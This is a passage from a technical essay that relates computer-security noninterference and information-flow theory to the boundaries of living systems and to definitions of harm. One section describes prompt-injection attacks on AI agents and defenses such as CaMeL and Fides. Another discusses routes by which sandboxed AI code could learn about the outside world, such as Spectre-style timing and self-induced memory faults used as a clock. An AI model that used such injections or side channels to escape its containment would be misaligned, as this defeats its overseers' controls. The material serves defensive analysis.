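Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, replaced the rules about files with a condition on what people see. They describe a system as a machine with a set of users, a set of states and a fixed starting state. A user's command moves the machine from one state to the next, and for each state a function gives what each user sees. Let w be any finite sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who issued it, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees after the machine has processed w. For a group of users G, let purge(w, G) be the same sequence with every command from G deleted. Then

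G does not interfere with G′ if out(w, u) = out(purge(w, G), u) for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

Noninterference means that nothing group G does changes what group G′ sees. This is confidentiality if G is the inside and G′ the outside, and integrity if the two groups are swapped.

Two users, Alice and Bob, share a disk with room for one file. Each can save a file or delete their own, and neither can read the other's. Anyone who tries to save to an occupied disk sees the message "disk full".

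| Commands in order | Bob sees | Bob sees once Alice's commands are deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Bob saves | "saved" | "saved" |
| Alice saves, Alice deletes, Bob saves | "saved" | "saved" |
| Alice saves, Bob saves | "disk full" | "saved" |

The bottom row shows that Alice interferes with Bob. Bob never reads her file, so neither of them breaks the access rules, but Alice can send him one bit at every attempt by filling or emptying the disk. If each user has reserved disk space, Bob's messages depend only on Bob's commands, the two columns agree for every sequence, and Alice doesn't interfere with him.

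Noninterference improves on Bell and LaPadula's model because it counts a covert channel as a violation even if no one has listed it. Purdue University's notes add that noninterference is weaker in another way, because it lets a low-level user copy one secret file over another. The user learns nothing, so confidentiality is intact, but the secret data has changed. An intruder who blindly rearranges a cell's chemistry likewise causes infiltration without exfiltration.

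The guarantee covers only the outputs in the model. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their function contains everything the system shows its users, and they don't try to describe what users learn in other ways. If Alice's work slows the machine down and Bob can time it, she can signal to him despite the reserved spaces, and the model leaves this out unless the analyst counts the delay as something Bob sees. The choice of outputs, like the choice of variables for P and E, can determine whether the analysis detects a leak.

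Goguen and Meseguer also treat security as a requirement that comes from a system's social setting. They define a policy as a set of noninterference statements, and a community has to work out its needs before writing one. One of their policies isolates a group completely, so that it neither affects the rest nor is affected by it. Another lets two groups affect each other only through a named set of commands, called a channel. Critch's definition works more like one fixed policy for all living systems, with four forbidden arrows, so it does not depend on what anyone wants.

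### Flow through a named intermediary

A boundary with perceptions and actions needs a policy that allows some influence, but only by a particular route. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages for a public network. Messages arrive in plain text on one side, called Red, and leave on the other side, called Black. The body of a message must pass through an encryption unit. The address has to stay readable, so it passes through a second unit, the bypass. Red may affect these two units, and the units may affect Black, but Red must never affect Black directly.

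The 1982 definition can't express this. Under that definition, Red does not interfere with Black only if deleting all of Red's commands changes nothing on the Black side, but without Red there would be no messages at all. Rushby argues that if A may affect B, B may affect C, and A may not interfere with C, the only sensible arrangement under the old definition is for B to consist of two parts isolated from each other, one receiving information from A and the other sending information to C. In a cell that satisfied this, the receptors would never pass information to the interior.

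Haigh and Young fixed this in the 1980s, and Rushby made the fix precise. An earlier command may influence an observer only if a chain of permitted steps could have carried its effect to the observer. The procedure for finding such commands goes through the sequence backwards with a list of parties that at first contains only the observer. If the party that issued a command may directly affect anyone on the list, the procedure keeps the command and adds that party to the list. Otherwise it deletes the command. The system is secure if the observer always sees the same thing with and without the deleted commands.

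Critch's directed Markov blanket has the same shape. Treat E, P, V and A as four parties and read the arrows of his diagram as the policy. The main route is a loop from E to P to V to A and back to E, and the four missing arrows are the forbidden direct influences. The backward reading then gives these results for an observer inside the viscera:

| Who acts, in order | Whose steps may affect the viscera |
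|---|---|
| E, then P | Both |
| P, then E | P only |
| E, then A | A only |
| E, then P, then E | P and the first step of E |

A needle through the membrane breaks the second row, because the environment acts last and the viscera change anyway.

The older multilevel models cannot restrict information flow to such a loop. Rushby proves that they correspond exactly to the transitive policies, in which A may affect C whenever A may affect B and B may affect C. Under a transitive policy, each of the four parties in the loop could affect every other, so a multilevel system would have to put them all on one level and could not forbid any flow between them.

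Rushby also proved, with a proof that a computer checked, that one can establish security over whole sequences by examining single steps. It is enough to assign each party a "view", a part of the machine's state, that meets three conditions:

- What a party sees depends only on its view.
- A step by someone who may not affect a party leaves that party's view unchanged.
- When a permitted step does change a party's view, the new view depends only on that party's old view and the view of whoever acted.

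The needle breaks the second condition. A membrane protein that passes on something it could not have detected breaks the third. Critch's one-step formulas are similar in that zero infiltration at every step means there is no leak over whole histories.

Rushby illustrates why the third condition matters with an example of two senders, a relay and a receiver. In the secure system, one sender puts 1 into a register (a small storage cell), the other puts 2 into a second register, the relay writes their sum into a third, and the receiver reads the third. In the insecure system, the receiver reads the first two registers and adds them itself. Haigh and Young had proposed their own single-step conditions, but Rushby argues that these don't distinguish the two systems, because they require the receiver's new view to depend only on its old view. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that their first attempt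 to formalise such policies was also wrong, so the requirement that information flow only through a given point seems harder to formalise than it looks.

Even the repaired definition has a gap. *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues, 2011) describes two secret sources, each of which reaches the same public observer through its own gatekeeper. Neither gatekeeper may know what the other's source does, so neither can know which source acted first. Yet a system can show the observer the order and still pass Haigh and Young's test, because deleting forbidden commands preserves the order of those that remain. Van der Meyden's stricter definition limits what each party knows to what the permitted messages could have carried. The underlying idea, as *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (van der Meyden, 2008) describes it, is that anything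 an agent knows about others should follow from the pooled knowledge of those who can affect it.

Critch's formula detects the same kind of leak in a body. Suppose a flash and a bang happen in random order, and the eye and the ear report in the same step, each signaling only that its event occurred. If the viscera then register which came first, that information isn't in P, so infiltration is one bit. Conditioning on P plays the same role as pooling the information in the channels.

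Eggert and colleagues also show that a computer can check a finite system against either Haigh and Young's definition or this stricter one in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the system's size. No general method exists for checking a still stricter variant of van der Meyden's. The polynomial-time checks need a complete list of the system's states, which can be available for software or a chip, but nobody has one for a cell.

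### Every input, and a yes or no

The security definitions don't use probabilities. Infiltration depends on φ, the distribution over histories, so a wide-open hole beside a pond that never changes has zero infiltration. Noninterference covers every sequence of commands, including those that nobody ever issues. If Alice fills the disk on 1% of attempts, Bob's screen gives him 0.081 bits per attempt about what she did, and if she never fills it, he gets zero bits. Under the security definition, she interferes with him in both cases because she is able to fill the disk.

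For a machine without randomness, noninterference holds exactly when the capacity of the route from Alice to Bob is zero, meaning that she can send him no information however she chooses her commands. If it holds, Bob's screen depends only on his own commands, so it gives no information about hers, whatever distribution she draws them from. If it fails for some sequence w, Alice can toss a coin to decide whether to issue her commands in w or stay silent. Bob can then read the result from his screen, which gives him one bit.

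As with capacity, someone must still decide which inputs count. But a list of possible inputs is easier to agree on than their probabilities, and a computer's designers have already written the list. The order of commands also replaces the time step, so perception doesn't count as a leak just because it is fast, as long as perceiving is a separate step.

The drawback is that noninterference gives only a yes-or-no answer. A system that rejects a wrong password reveals something about the right one, so it violates noninterference just as a system that prints the password does. A guess at a random four-digit PIN reveals about 0.0015 bits on average, but noninterference doesn't measure the size of a flow, so it can't show how much such small flows matter.

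A system can also violate noninterference without leaking any information. Suppose that before Alice's bit reaches Bob, the machine flips it or leaves it alone according to a secret fair coin. Bob learns nothing about Alice's bit from the result. But for any fixed result of the coin, changing Alice's bit changes what Bob sees, so Alice interferes with him. Purdue University's notes use a cipher of this kind to suggest that noninterference may be too strong.

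David Sutherland's alternative, nondeducibility, requires only that whatever the low side sees be compatible with everything the high side might have done. A system that scrambles with a fair coin meets this requirement, but nondeducibility ignores how likely each possibility is. The notes point out that the system still counts as secure if the scrambling bit is 0 in 99% of cases. Bob could then assume that it is 0, and by Shannon's measure he would learn 0.92 of Alice's one bit. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* objects that nondeducibility describes the sharing of information and not its flow. The same objection applies to mutual information. McLean offers a definition based on flow instead, and finds it "very tricky" to treat causes correctly in it.

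### Permission to cross

Real systems must let some secrets out, which is called declassification, and let some outside data in, which is called endorsement. Programmers mark in the code where each may happen. Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* gives the password check as a standard case for declassification, because the visitor has to learn whether the guess was right. Accepting an order from an online form after checking its format is an example of endorsement.

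In Critch's scheme, the active boundary declassifies and the passive boundary endorses. For example, speaking makes part of the brain's state public, and light reaching the retina makes part of the environment something the brain may act on. A programmer who declassifies or endorses data writes each permission for a stated purpose, while Critch permits whatever passes through A and P. Intransitive noninterference also doesn't restrict the content that passes through a permitted channel. Rushby calls specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do a separate problem, and the policy would still hold if the bypass copied the whole message into the address.

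Permission can also change over time. Goguen and Meseguer let a noninterference requirement depend on the commands issued so far. Suppose Bob tries a command he has no right to use, Alice then grants him the right, and he tries again. Under their policy, his first attempt must not change what anyone sees, but his second may. This formally models a party opening its own boundary, but only in systems that record who may do what.

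An attacker may try to influence the information flows that a policy permits instead of evading the policy. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) combines two restrictions against this. Under the first, which earlier researchers called robust declassification, people the system doesn't trust must not influence what it releases. A drug that makes someone confess would break this rule, because it uses a breach of integrity to cause a breach of confidentiality.

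The second restriction, transparent endorsement, is their own. It reverses the first by letting the system accept data from somebody only if that person could have read it. In their example of a sealed-bid auction, Bob can't see Alice's bid, but if the program lets him submit "Alice's bid plus one", he wins every time without learning what she offered. The system must refuse his bid because it depends on a secret he cannot read. With both restrictions, a type system (an automatic check on a program's source code) can prove that no attacker exploits the program's exceptions.

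Clarkson and Schneider (2010), in *Quantification of Integrity*, went beyond yes or no and measured integrity in bits. They define contamination as the information that untrusted inputs give about trusted outputs, once the trusted inputs are known:

contamination = I(untrusted inputs; trusted outputs | trusted inputs)

If E stands for the untrusted inputs, V, A and P for the trusted inputs, and V′ and A′ for the trusted outputs, this is the same as Critch's infiltration at a single step, which came twelve years later. The substitution also shows that Critch's formula assumes every perception is endorsed in advance, because it treats P as a trusted input even though P comes from outside.

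Clarkson and Schneider's second kind of measure, suppression, has no counterpart in Critch's definition. Suppression is the amount of information that should have reached the output but didn't, because of noise, error or an attacker. Suppose somebody jams the receptors of the intact four-bit system, so that P is a fresh random bit at each step and no longer copies the environment. The system then loses one bit per step about its surroundings, but infiltration stays at zero because the viscera still take their input only from P. Critch's definition doesn't treat this loss as damage, because it counts only the information that gets in.

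### Artificial agents that read untrusted text

Since 2025, engineers have applied the same theory to AI agents that read e-mail and web pages on a user's behalf. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in this text, and the agent may follow them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that divides the work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to fulfil it. The other reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as a date or an address, but it can't use any tools. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks a policy before every tool call. Hidden instructions therefore can't add a step to the program, and private data can't go to recipients whom the policy excludes. On AgentDojo, a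 set of simulated office tasks with injection attacks, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that labels data for both confidentiality and integrity and updates the agent's own labels as it reads. This resembles Biba's policy in which a user's integrity level drops to that of the least trusted data they have read. To keep the agent trustworthy, Fides can store an untrusted document where the agent can't read it and have a separate model answer a narrow question about it. A yes-or-no answer limits an attacker's influence through the document to one bit.

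Neither design checks whether the permitted values are true, so a false sentence in an e-mail can still end up in a summary and mislead the user. The guarantees also depend on how good the policies are. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that side channels remain. For example, if a plan fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who counts the requests can learn the number.

### Which direction is easier to seal?

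Dalrymple (2022), in *Side-channels*, brought this older theory to the discussion of AI safety. He accepts that it is nearly impossible to stop a running computer from leaking information, because everything it does gives off heat, sound, magnetic fields and timing signals. But he argues that one can prevent a program inside the computer from learning about the outside world. If the machine computes a mathematical function correctly, the result depends only on the inputs, and the same function could be running on any computer.

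Dalrymple sets two conditions. The inputs must be equally likely in a universe with quite different physics and different builders, as they are for a program that learns Go by playing against itself. The sandbox, the sealed environment in which the program runs, must provide no clock, network or randomness, and must correct memory errors. Exfiltration from a physical machine can't reach zero, but infiltration into a computation can come extremely close. The first condition is harder to meet, because a model that trains on text from the internet receives facts about people and viruses through its permitted inputs. Dalrymple says that the usual datasets don't meet this condition.

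Commenters raised Spectre, an attack in which code inside a sandbox, such as a script on a web page, reads memory it shouldn't have access to. Dalrymple replied that such code needs a source of unpredictability, usually a timer, and that blockchain programs already run without one because every computer in the network has to get the same result. Others noted that rounding errors in arithmetic can reveal something about the processor. For memory errors, Dalrymple cited rates of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours, and 1 to 3 million device-hours for training the 2020 language model GPT-3. Those figures imply 0.0002 to 0.06 expected faults in the whole run, too few for a program to learn anything from them.

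This figure covers accidental faults, but the more serious objection is that a program can cause faults. Repeatedly writing to the same memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring cells, and the number of writes this takes may depend on how quickly they follow one another. A program that could count them would have a crude clock. The commenter who suggested this claimed only that nobody has ruled out every trick of this kind. Dalrymple's argument also doesn't show that the computation is safe from people outside it, who can open the case and attach electrodes to the memory.

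## Baselines: compared with what is a crossing a violation?

Every real boundary leaks a little, so a definition that counted any leak as a violation would count every living system as always breached. A usable definition has to compare the leak with a baseline. Dalrymple compares it with the leak there would have been otherwise, in a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), a post that proposes to define much of a person's safety as the preservation of their boundary.

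### Piercing as added prediction error

Dalrymple's definition uses a concrete physical model of the world, as detailed as possible, and an abstract model that divides its variables into inside, boundary and outside, with no direct arrows between inside and outside. Piercing a boundary means making the abstract model's prediction error larger than it would otherwise have been, and the concrete model determines what would otherwise have happened. He measures the error relative to the best model that has the same variables but allows any dependence across the boundary.

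Subtracting the unrestricted model's error removes ordinary unpredictability. If a cell turns left or right at random, both models have an error of one bit per turn, so the excess error is zero. If a chemical that seeps in through a hole determines the turn, the unrestricted model can predict it but the boundary model can't. The excess error is then one bit per turn, provided the chemical is present half the time.

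In Critch's terms, the inward half of the boundary model is a decision rule. If we measure error by KL divergence, its excess error is the rule's description error, which for a best-fitting boundary model is just the infiltration. If the model also contains a best-fitting situation rule, one adds the exfiltration and any dependence between the two sides within a single step. (Critch's formulas miss that last part, so this is a small improvement.)

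The new element is the counterfactual:

piercing by an act = excess error with the act − excess error without it

Suppose an old injury leaves a hole in the four-bit system that is open one time in ten, so that infiltration is 0.052 bits per step. Somebody then widens the hole until it is open half the time, and infiltration rises to 0.311 bits per step. That person is responsible for the increase of 0.259 bits per step, and the rest comes from the old injury.

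### Three baselines

"Without the act" is less definite than it looks, and Dalrymple's answers to particular cases rely on more than one comparison. One can compare a crossing with:

- inaction, meaning what would have happened if the actor had done nothing;
- operating conditions, Dalrymple's term for the range of states in which the boundary normally works;
- the system's own decision rule, fitted before the event and continued through it.

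The inaction baseline needs a causal model good enough to predict what would have happened without the act. It also needs a definition of doing nothing, which is harder to give for a machine that is already in control of something. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, too soon for its driver, Bob, who would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Doing nothing would have injured him more, so by the inaction baseline the car protected him. Bob objects that the car should have alerted him, because he would have swerved around the obstacle.

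"Had the actor done nothing" also differs from "had the actor not done this". In another of their examples, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes but would otherwise have sprayed both. Compared with that alternative, he benefited Batman. An attacker shouldn't be able to reduce the size of a violation by having planned something worse, so inaction is the better baseline here.

An AI system that checked its own plans this way would have to rely on its model of the world, which might be wrong. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm of an AI's decision as the expected utility lost compared with a default decision. Its results suggest that observers can approximately infer from data how much harm the AI believes it causes.

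Using operating conditions as the baseline requires only a record of ordinary interactions, with no simulation of other histories. Someone still has to choose whose interactions to use and from which period. The baseline also treats whatever is common as acceptable, which is why Dalrymple calls advertising a weak point of the approach. It can also count harmless novelty as a violation, such as the new patterns of light that reach a short-sighted person's retina through their first pair of glasses.

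The decision-rule baseline follows from Critch's view that a crossing, such as paramecia exchanging DNA, is not a violation if it accords with the organism's own decision rule. This baseline requires a rule fitted to the particular system before the event, but no model of what anyone else might have done. However, a decision rule refers to V, so fitting one to a person in any detail requires exfiltrating information from inside them.

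Only the inaction baseline identifies who is responsible. If lightning strikes someone, their inside leaves its operating conditions and stops following its decision rule, but no actor has pierced their boundary.

### Five cases

A commenter on the post asked whether seven acts, two of them about advertising, would count as piercing. For each of the other five, the table gives Dalrymple's verdict and shows whether the act raises the relevant prediction error under each baseline. The inaction and operating-conditions columns use his model of a typical person.

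| Act | Dalrymple's verdict | Compared with inaction | Compared with operating conditions | Compared with the person's own decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Destroying all their food sources | Almost surely not | Only if the model predicts meals | Only if the model predicts meals | Only once they starve |
| Withholding a cure | Definitely not | No | Yes, through the disease | Yes, through the disease |
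| Enclosing their house in concrete while they are inside | Probably | Yes, unless they were already confined | Yes | No |
| Giving them food they would have bought | Probably not | No | No | No |

Speech and free food are easy cases, because all three baselines agree with Dalrymple. He sees no fundamental difference between sound and touch. For him, the test is whether information takes its usual route through the senses. Speech would pierce the boundary only if it damaged the listener, meaning it caused internal changes that aren't well described as mental states, or otherwise exceeded operating conditions. Free food is acceptable as long as the person has the usual control over whether to take it.

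The concrete is more revealing because it causes no infiltration. The person sees the wall through P and decides what to do about it, as before. Walking towards the street no longer gets them there, but someone who knows A, P and E can predict this because the concrete is part of E. Exfiltration is therefore also zero, and a boundary model refitted to the new situation has no excess error.

Dalrymple reaches his verdict because people can normally walk between nearby streets, and a model of typical people expects this. The error comes from keeping that model fixed. Suppose the person tries to leave on half of all days, and the model gives each attempt a 99% chance of success. After the concrete sets, every attempt fails, an outcome to which the model gave a 1% chance. Each failure is a surprise of 6.6 bits, so the average is 3.3 bits per day. All of this surprise is distance from the best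 rule, and none of it is leakage. His definition's verdict on imprisonment therefore comes entirely from the choice of reference model.

The same reasoning casts doubt on his verdict about food. A model of typical people could also predict that someone who goes to the market comes home with a meal. Destroying every food source makes that prediction fail, just as concrete makes the prediction about streets fail. Dalrymple reaches different verdicts only if his abstract model includes where people can go but not what they can get. He leaves food, like clean water, to separate rules. That may be sensible, but prediction error alone doesn't justify it. If the model predicts that the person stays alive, starvation will eventually produce a large error, so the verdict also depends on how long one measures.

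Dalrymple reasons that withholding a cure has no counterfactual impact because it is only a failure to help. Another commenter asked whether this holds even if the disease is about to breach the boundary and the cure would prevent it. It does under the inaction baseline, since the person who withholds the cure has done nothing. Intercepting a cure that somebody else has sent does have an impact, because the cure would have arrived if the interceptor had done nothing.

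Another participant answered the same cases without treating piercing as an objective fact, and proposed asking whose action would best prevent the outcome. On this view, someone distracted by a voice should usually learn to be less distractible, but society blames a person who blows an air horn into someone's ear. Whether destroying food or pouring concrete counts as piercing would depend on how far a person's boundary extends, especially whether it includes property and legal rights. Someone else replied that their own food sources belong to a farmer. Property rights would then protect the farmer, not the person who goes hungry.

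### Earlier wrongs and slow drift

Dalrymple concedes that the concrete would add no prediction error if the person in the house were already effectively imprisoned. In the example, a locked door already produces 3.3 bits of error per day, and pouring concrete outside it doesn't change that figure. By this measure, pouring the concrete doesn't violate the boundary, because the baseline already includes the earlier wrong of locking the person in.

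The difference is zero only while the prisoner would have stayed locked in anyway. If the jailer would have opened the door on day 10 and the concrete holds until day 100, the person who poured it is responsible for 90 days of error, about 300 bits. An inaction baseline therefore has to cover the whole future, not just the moment of the act.

Two other problems remain even then. Suppose two people each fit a lock to the same door at once. If either had done nothing, the other lock would still have held, so by the inaction baseline neither has violated the boundary, although together they have imprisoned someone. Now suppose the prisoner gives up after a month and stops trying the door. The model of a typical person then makes no wrong predictions about attempts to leave, because there are no attempts, and the measured error falls to zero. Detecting the imprisonment would require asking what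 would happen if the prisoner tried, which means setting A by intervention instead of waiting to observe it.

Habituation lowers the baseline even when no single wrong is large. Suppose a hundred people each widen the hole in the four-bit system, raising the leak probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Each person adds between 0.005 and 0.04 bits of infiltration. A protector that ignored any act adding less than 0.05 bits would ignore all hundred, and the boundary would end up fully open, with one bit of infiltration.

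Operating conditions drift if the record of what is normal keeps updating. Conversation is about 60 decibels and an air horn about 120. Suppose the noise around someone starts at 60 decibels and rises by one decibel a month, and any level within 10 decibels of the past year's average counts as normal. The current level never exceeds that average by more than 6.5 decibels, so after five years noise as loud as an air horn counts as normal. If the normal range had stayed fixed at 50 to 70 decibels, the noise would have left it in month 11.

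The decision-rule baseline has the same weakness if one refits the rule as the system changes. Someone whose habits shift a little every week always follows last week's rule closely.

### Defaults in the theory of harm

Philosophers have worked for longer on a similar problem, how to define harm. On the most widely accepted account, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. This has the same form as Dalrymple's definition, with well-being in place of prediction error. Richens, Beard and Thompson formalized this account in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) by comparing each act with a default action, such as giving a placebo or following standard clinical practice.

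They also count losses separately from gains. Suppose a disease kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both, 80% of patients recover. But the second treatment kills some patients who would have recovered untreated (10% of all patients), while the first kills nobody. Their measure of harm is the average of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility), so a gain for one patient can't cancel a loss for another.

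Dalrymple's definition lets increases and decreases in infiltration cancel if it is read as a difference between two averages. Someone who seals one hole in a membrane and drills another of the same size leaves infiltration unchanged, so the definition doesn't count the new hole as piercing the membrane. Taking the maximum case by case would count the new hole whenever it disturbs the inside and the old one would not have.

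Beckers and colleagues object to default actions, because an agent who takes the default action then causes no harm by definition. A doctor may prescribe the standard medicine and the patient may have a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. The doctor followed the guidelines, but the medicine still harmed the patient. They use a default utility instead, a level of well-being against which one compares the outcome. On their definition, an act harms someone if both of these conditions hold:

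- The outcome is worse for them than the default.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

A harm is "strict" if the alternative would not have been even worse. If Bob's default is to be uninjured, the car that steered into the fence harmed him, but not strictly when compared with doing nothing, which would have been worse for him. If the car could realistically have alerted him instead, and he would then have avoided the crash, the harm was strict.

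Beckers and colleagues also use a more careful test for causation than asking what would have happened otherwise. If Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him, he would have died anyway, so by the simple comparison the heart attack did no harm. Their test allows some facts to be held fixed, including the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him. With that fact fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death. For the same reason, a needle that enters a cell moments before another needle would have is a violation.

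This test can handle the prisoner case. Removing only the lock or only the concrete leaves the person confined, while removing both frees them, so on their definition the two barriers together cause the confinement and each is part of the cause. If the default is ordinary freedom, the lock and the concrete jointly harm the prisoner, and whoever poured the concrete shares responsibility. If the default is the prisoner's situation just before the concrete was poured, there is no harm. An earlier wrong therefore lowers the baseline only if we let it lower the default.

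One could apply this to boundaries by fixing a default level of prediction error, such as that of a free and healthy person, and asking which acts together raise the error above it. That seems to me the best available repair of Dalrymple's definition, but someone has to justify the default.

Beckers and colleagues use two cases with the same causal structure to show how much a judgment of harm depends on the default. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, and he considers tipping a waiter but doesn't. Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, so the default is not having them and he isn't harmed. In the United States the waiter could expect a tip, so not tipping is a harm, while in much of Europe it isn't. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default and expect reasonable people to disagree.

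In the case of the withheld cure, a farmer who happens to own the medicine and a doctor on duty both do nothing, but most people would say that only the doctor has wronged the patient. One proposal is to start from a default in which nobody controls anyone else, then add the duties people have accepted, such as a doctor's contract or a law that requires bystanders to attempt a rescue. The boundary would supply the default, but the added duties come from agreements and law and can't be derived by measuring information flow.

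A companion paper by the same three authors, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), measures harm from the default or the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. If a waiter can expect a $10 tip and a customer who considered leaving $15 leaves $4, the harm is $6, not $11. For a boundary, this would mean that nobody is responsible for failing to make it tighter than the default.

Even a careful comparison at each step can go wrong if the standard changes. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show this in *Counterfactual Harm* with a hypothetical trial of tuberculosis treatments, ranking outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

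| Treatment | Outcomes, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 keep a latent infection (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Doctors adopt a new treatment if it leaves at least as many patients better off as worse off, compared with the current standard. Strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, so they become the standard. Weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, so they become the new standard. But weak antibiotics do worse than no treatment for between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients, even though each change passed the test.

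Sawant and Stensrud attribute the cycle to a measure that counts how many people lose but not how much they lose. They prefer to compare expected utilities, which can't produce such a cycle. (With the ranks as utilities, all three treatments score 3.5.) Excess error in bits can't produce one either, because each situation has a single value and the differences between successive situations add up. The hundred small increases in the leak sum to exactly one bit, so a protector who kept a running total from a fixed starting point would detect the drift that a separate test of each act misses.

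A fixed starting point suits an adult better than a child. A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* asks how the theory should describe a baby, which has no boundary before conception and gradually acquires one, or a dying person, who loses agency over years. If the baseline is a newborn's decision rule, everything the child learns adds to the prediction error. But a baseline that moves as a child learns can also move as other people slowly wear someone down, and prediction error doesn't distinguish the two cases.

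## How much flow is a violation

Once someone has chosen a baseline, a rule against violations has to specify how many bits of flow above it are too many. Noninterference sets the limit at zero, which no cell or person meets. Security engineers also use looser limits. A typical one, given in *Belief in Information Flow*, allows at most k bits to leak each time a program runs. Critch calls a living boundary approximate, but *«Boundaries», Part 3a* gives no value for k. A per-run limit is also harder to apply to a living system, which keeps going, than to a program, which usually stops and so has a final total leak.

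### Adding up over time

Critch leaves open whether to average the leaks at separate steps or take their maximum, and the choice changes what a limit in bits means. Suppose somebody injects a cell at step 500,000 of a million with one of about a million equally likely mixtures, each of which would leave the interior in a different state. About 20 bits get in at that step and none at any other, so the average is 0.00002 bits per step and the maximum is 20 bits.

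Limiting the maximum to one bit per step stops the needle but allows a leak of one bit at every step, which can put the same 20 bits into the cell within 20 steps. The maximum also depends on step length. If the needle delivers its contents evenly over one second, the maximum is 20 bits with one-second steps and one bit with steps of a twentieth of a second. Limiting the average to 0.00002 bits per step allows one such needle per million steps. Over a billion steps, it allows 20,000 bits, which could all arrive at once.

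A limit on total infiltration over a moving window restricts both sudden and steady leaks. Infiltration is never negative, so if the total over any 1,000 consecutive steps stays below 5 bits, no single step can exceed 5 bits and no steady leak can exceed 0.005 bits per step. Someone still has to choose the window length, and the time the system needs to repair itself seems reasonable. A cell that reseals its membrane within a minute may survive one small leak an hour but not sixty in the same minute.

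### Rare attacks

In the needle example, the time of the breach is certain and only the contents vary. If the breach itself is random, the maximum doesn't help either, because the formula averages over all possible histories at each step before taking the maximum across steps.

Suppose that at each step there is a one-in-a-million chance that a poison enters the pond. It passes through the membrane without touching a receptor and always kills the cell. V, A and P give no warning, so infiltration is the entropy of the event "poison or no poison":

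H(0.000001) = 0.000001 × log₂(1,000,000) + 0.999999 × log₂(1/0.999999) ≈ 0.00002 bits

The poison's arrival carries about 20 bits, but the average weights it by its probability, which is one in a million at each step. Infiltration is the same at every step while the cell lives, so its maximum over those steps equals its average. The cell has a 37% chance of surviving a million steps.

Suppose the temperature of a room varies at random among eight levels, too close together for the person in it to feel the difference, and each level leaves a slightly different trace in the person's blood chemistry. Infiltration is then 3 bits per step, about 140,000 times as much as from the poison, but the person is no worse off.

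The table shows how often a poison like this one could come without exceeding a given limit on infiltration.

| Limit in bits per step | Most frequent lethal attack within the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | One step in 180 |
| 0.001 | One step in 15,000 |
| 0.00002 | One step in 1.1 million |
| 0.000001 | One step in 26 million |

A low enough limit therefore rules out an attack at any given rate, but every limit in the table also rules out the harmless trace of the room's temperature.

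One could instead score each event separately in bits, as local transfer entropy does. The poison then scores 20 bits when it comes, but so does a harmless temperature that occurs one time in a million, and a poison that comes at every second step scores only one bit. The score measures how unusual an event is, which has little to do with how much damage it does.

### Which bits give a secret away

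Rarity causes the same problem for secrets. Aarhus University's lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduce an example that the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith published in 2009. A program holds a secret number, with every value equally likely, and an observer sees the program's output. For a 64-bit secret, Smith's first program prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. His second program always prints the last 9 bits.

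The first program's output has an entropy of 8.17 bits. Because the secret determines the output, this is also their mutual information. The second program leaks 9 bits, so it is slightly worse by Shannon's measure, and a limit of 8.5 bits would forbid it but allow the first. Yet the first program reveals the whole secret one time in eight. An observer who sees the second program's output still has 55 unknown bits, and the chance of guessing them all is about one in 36 quadrillion.

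Smith's remedy was to measure the threat directly. The vulnerability of a secret X is the probability that an adversary guesses it correctly in one try:

V(X) = max p(x)

The vulnerability after an observation is the same quantity for each possible output, averaged over the outputs. To get a number in bits, Smith takes log₂(1/V), which is called min-entropy. The min-entropy leakage is the amount by which an observation lowers it, or equivalently

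min-entropy leakage = log₂(vulnerability after / vulnerability before)

An adversary with m guesses succeeds with probability at most m times V, so a tiny V protects against a moderate number of guesses, not just one. The table adds Smith's third program, which always prints all but the last 3 bits.

| What the program prints | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of guessing the secret |
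|---|---|---|---|
| The whole secret one time in eight, otherwise 1 | 8.17 bits | 61 bits | 1 in 8 |
| The last 9 bits | 9 bits | 9 bits | 1 in 36 quadrillion |
| All but the last 3 bits | 61 bits | 61 bits | 1 in 8 |

Min-entropy leakage differs between the first and second programs but is the same for the first and third. An observer of the third program never knows the secret for certain but always narrows it down to eight values. Whether that is better or worse than occasionally revealing the whole secret, as the first program does, depends on what the secret is for. If it is a password and the system locks after one wrong attempt, the two are equally bad. If it is someone's location in metres, the third program is much worse, because it reveals the location to within 8 metres every time.

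### Counting what an adversary gains

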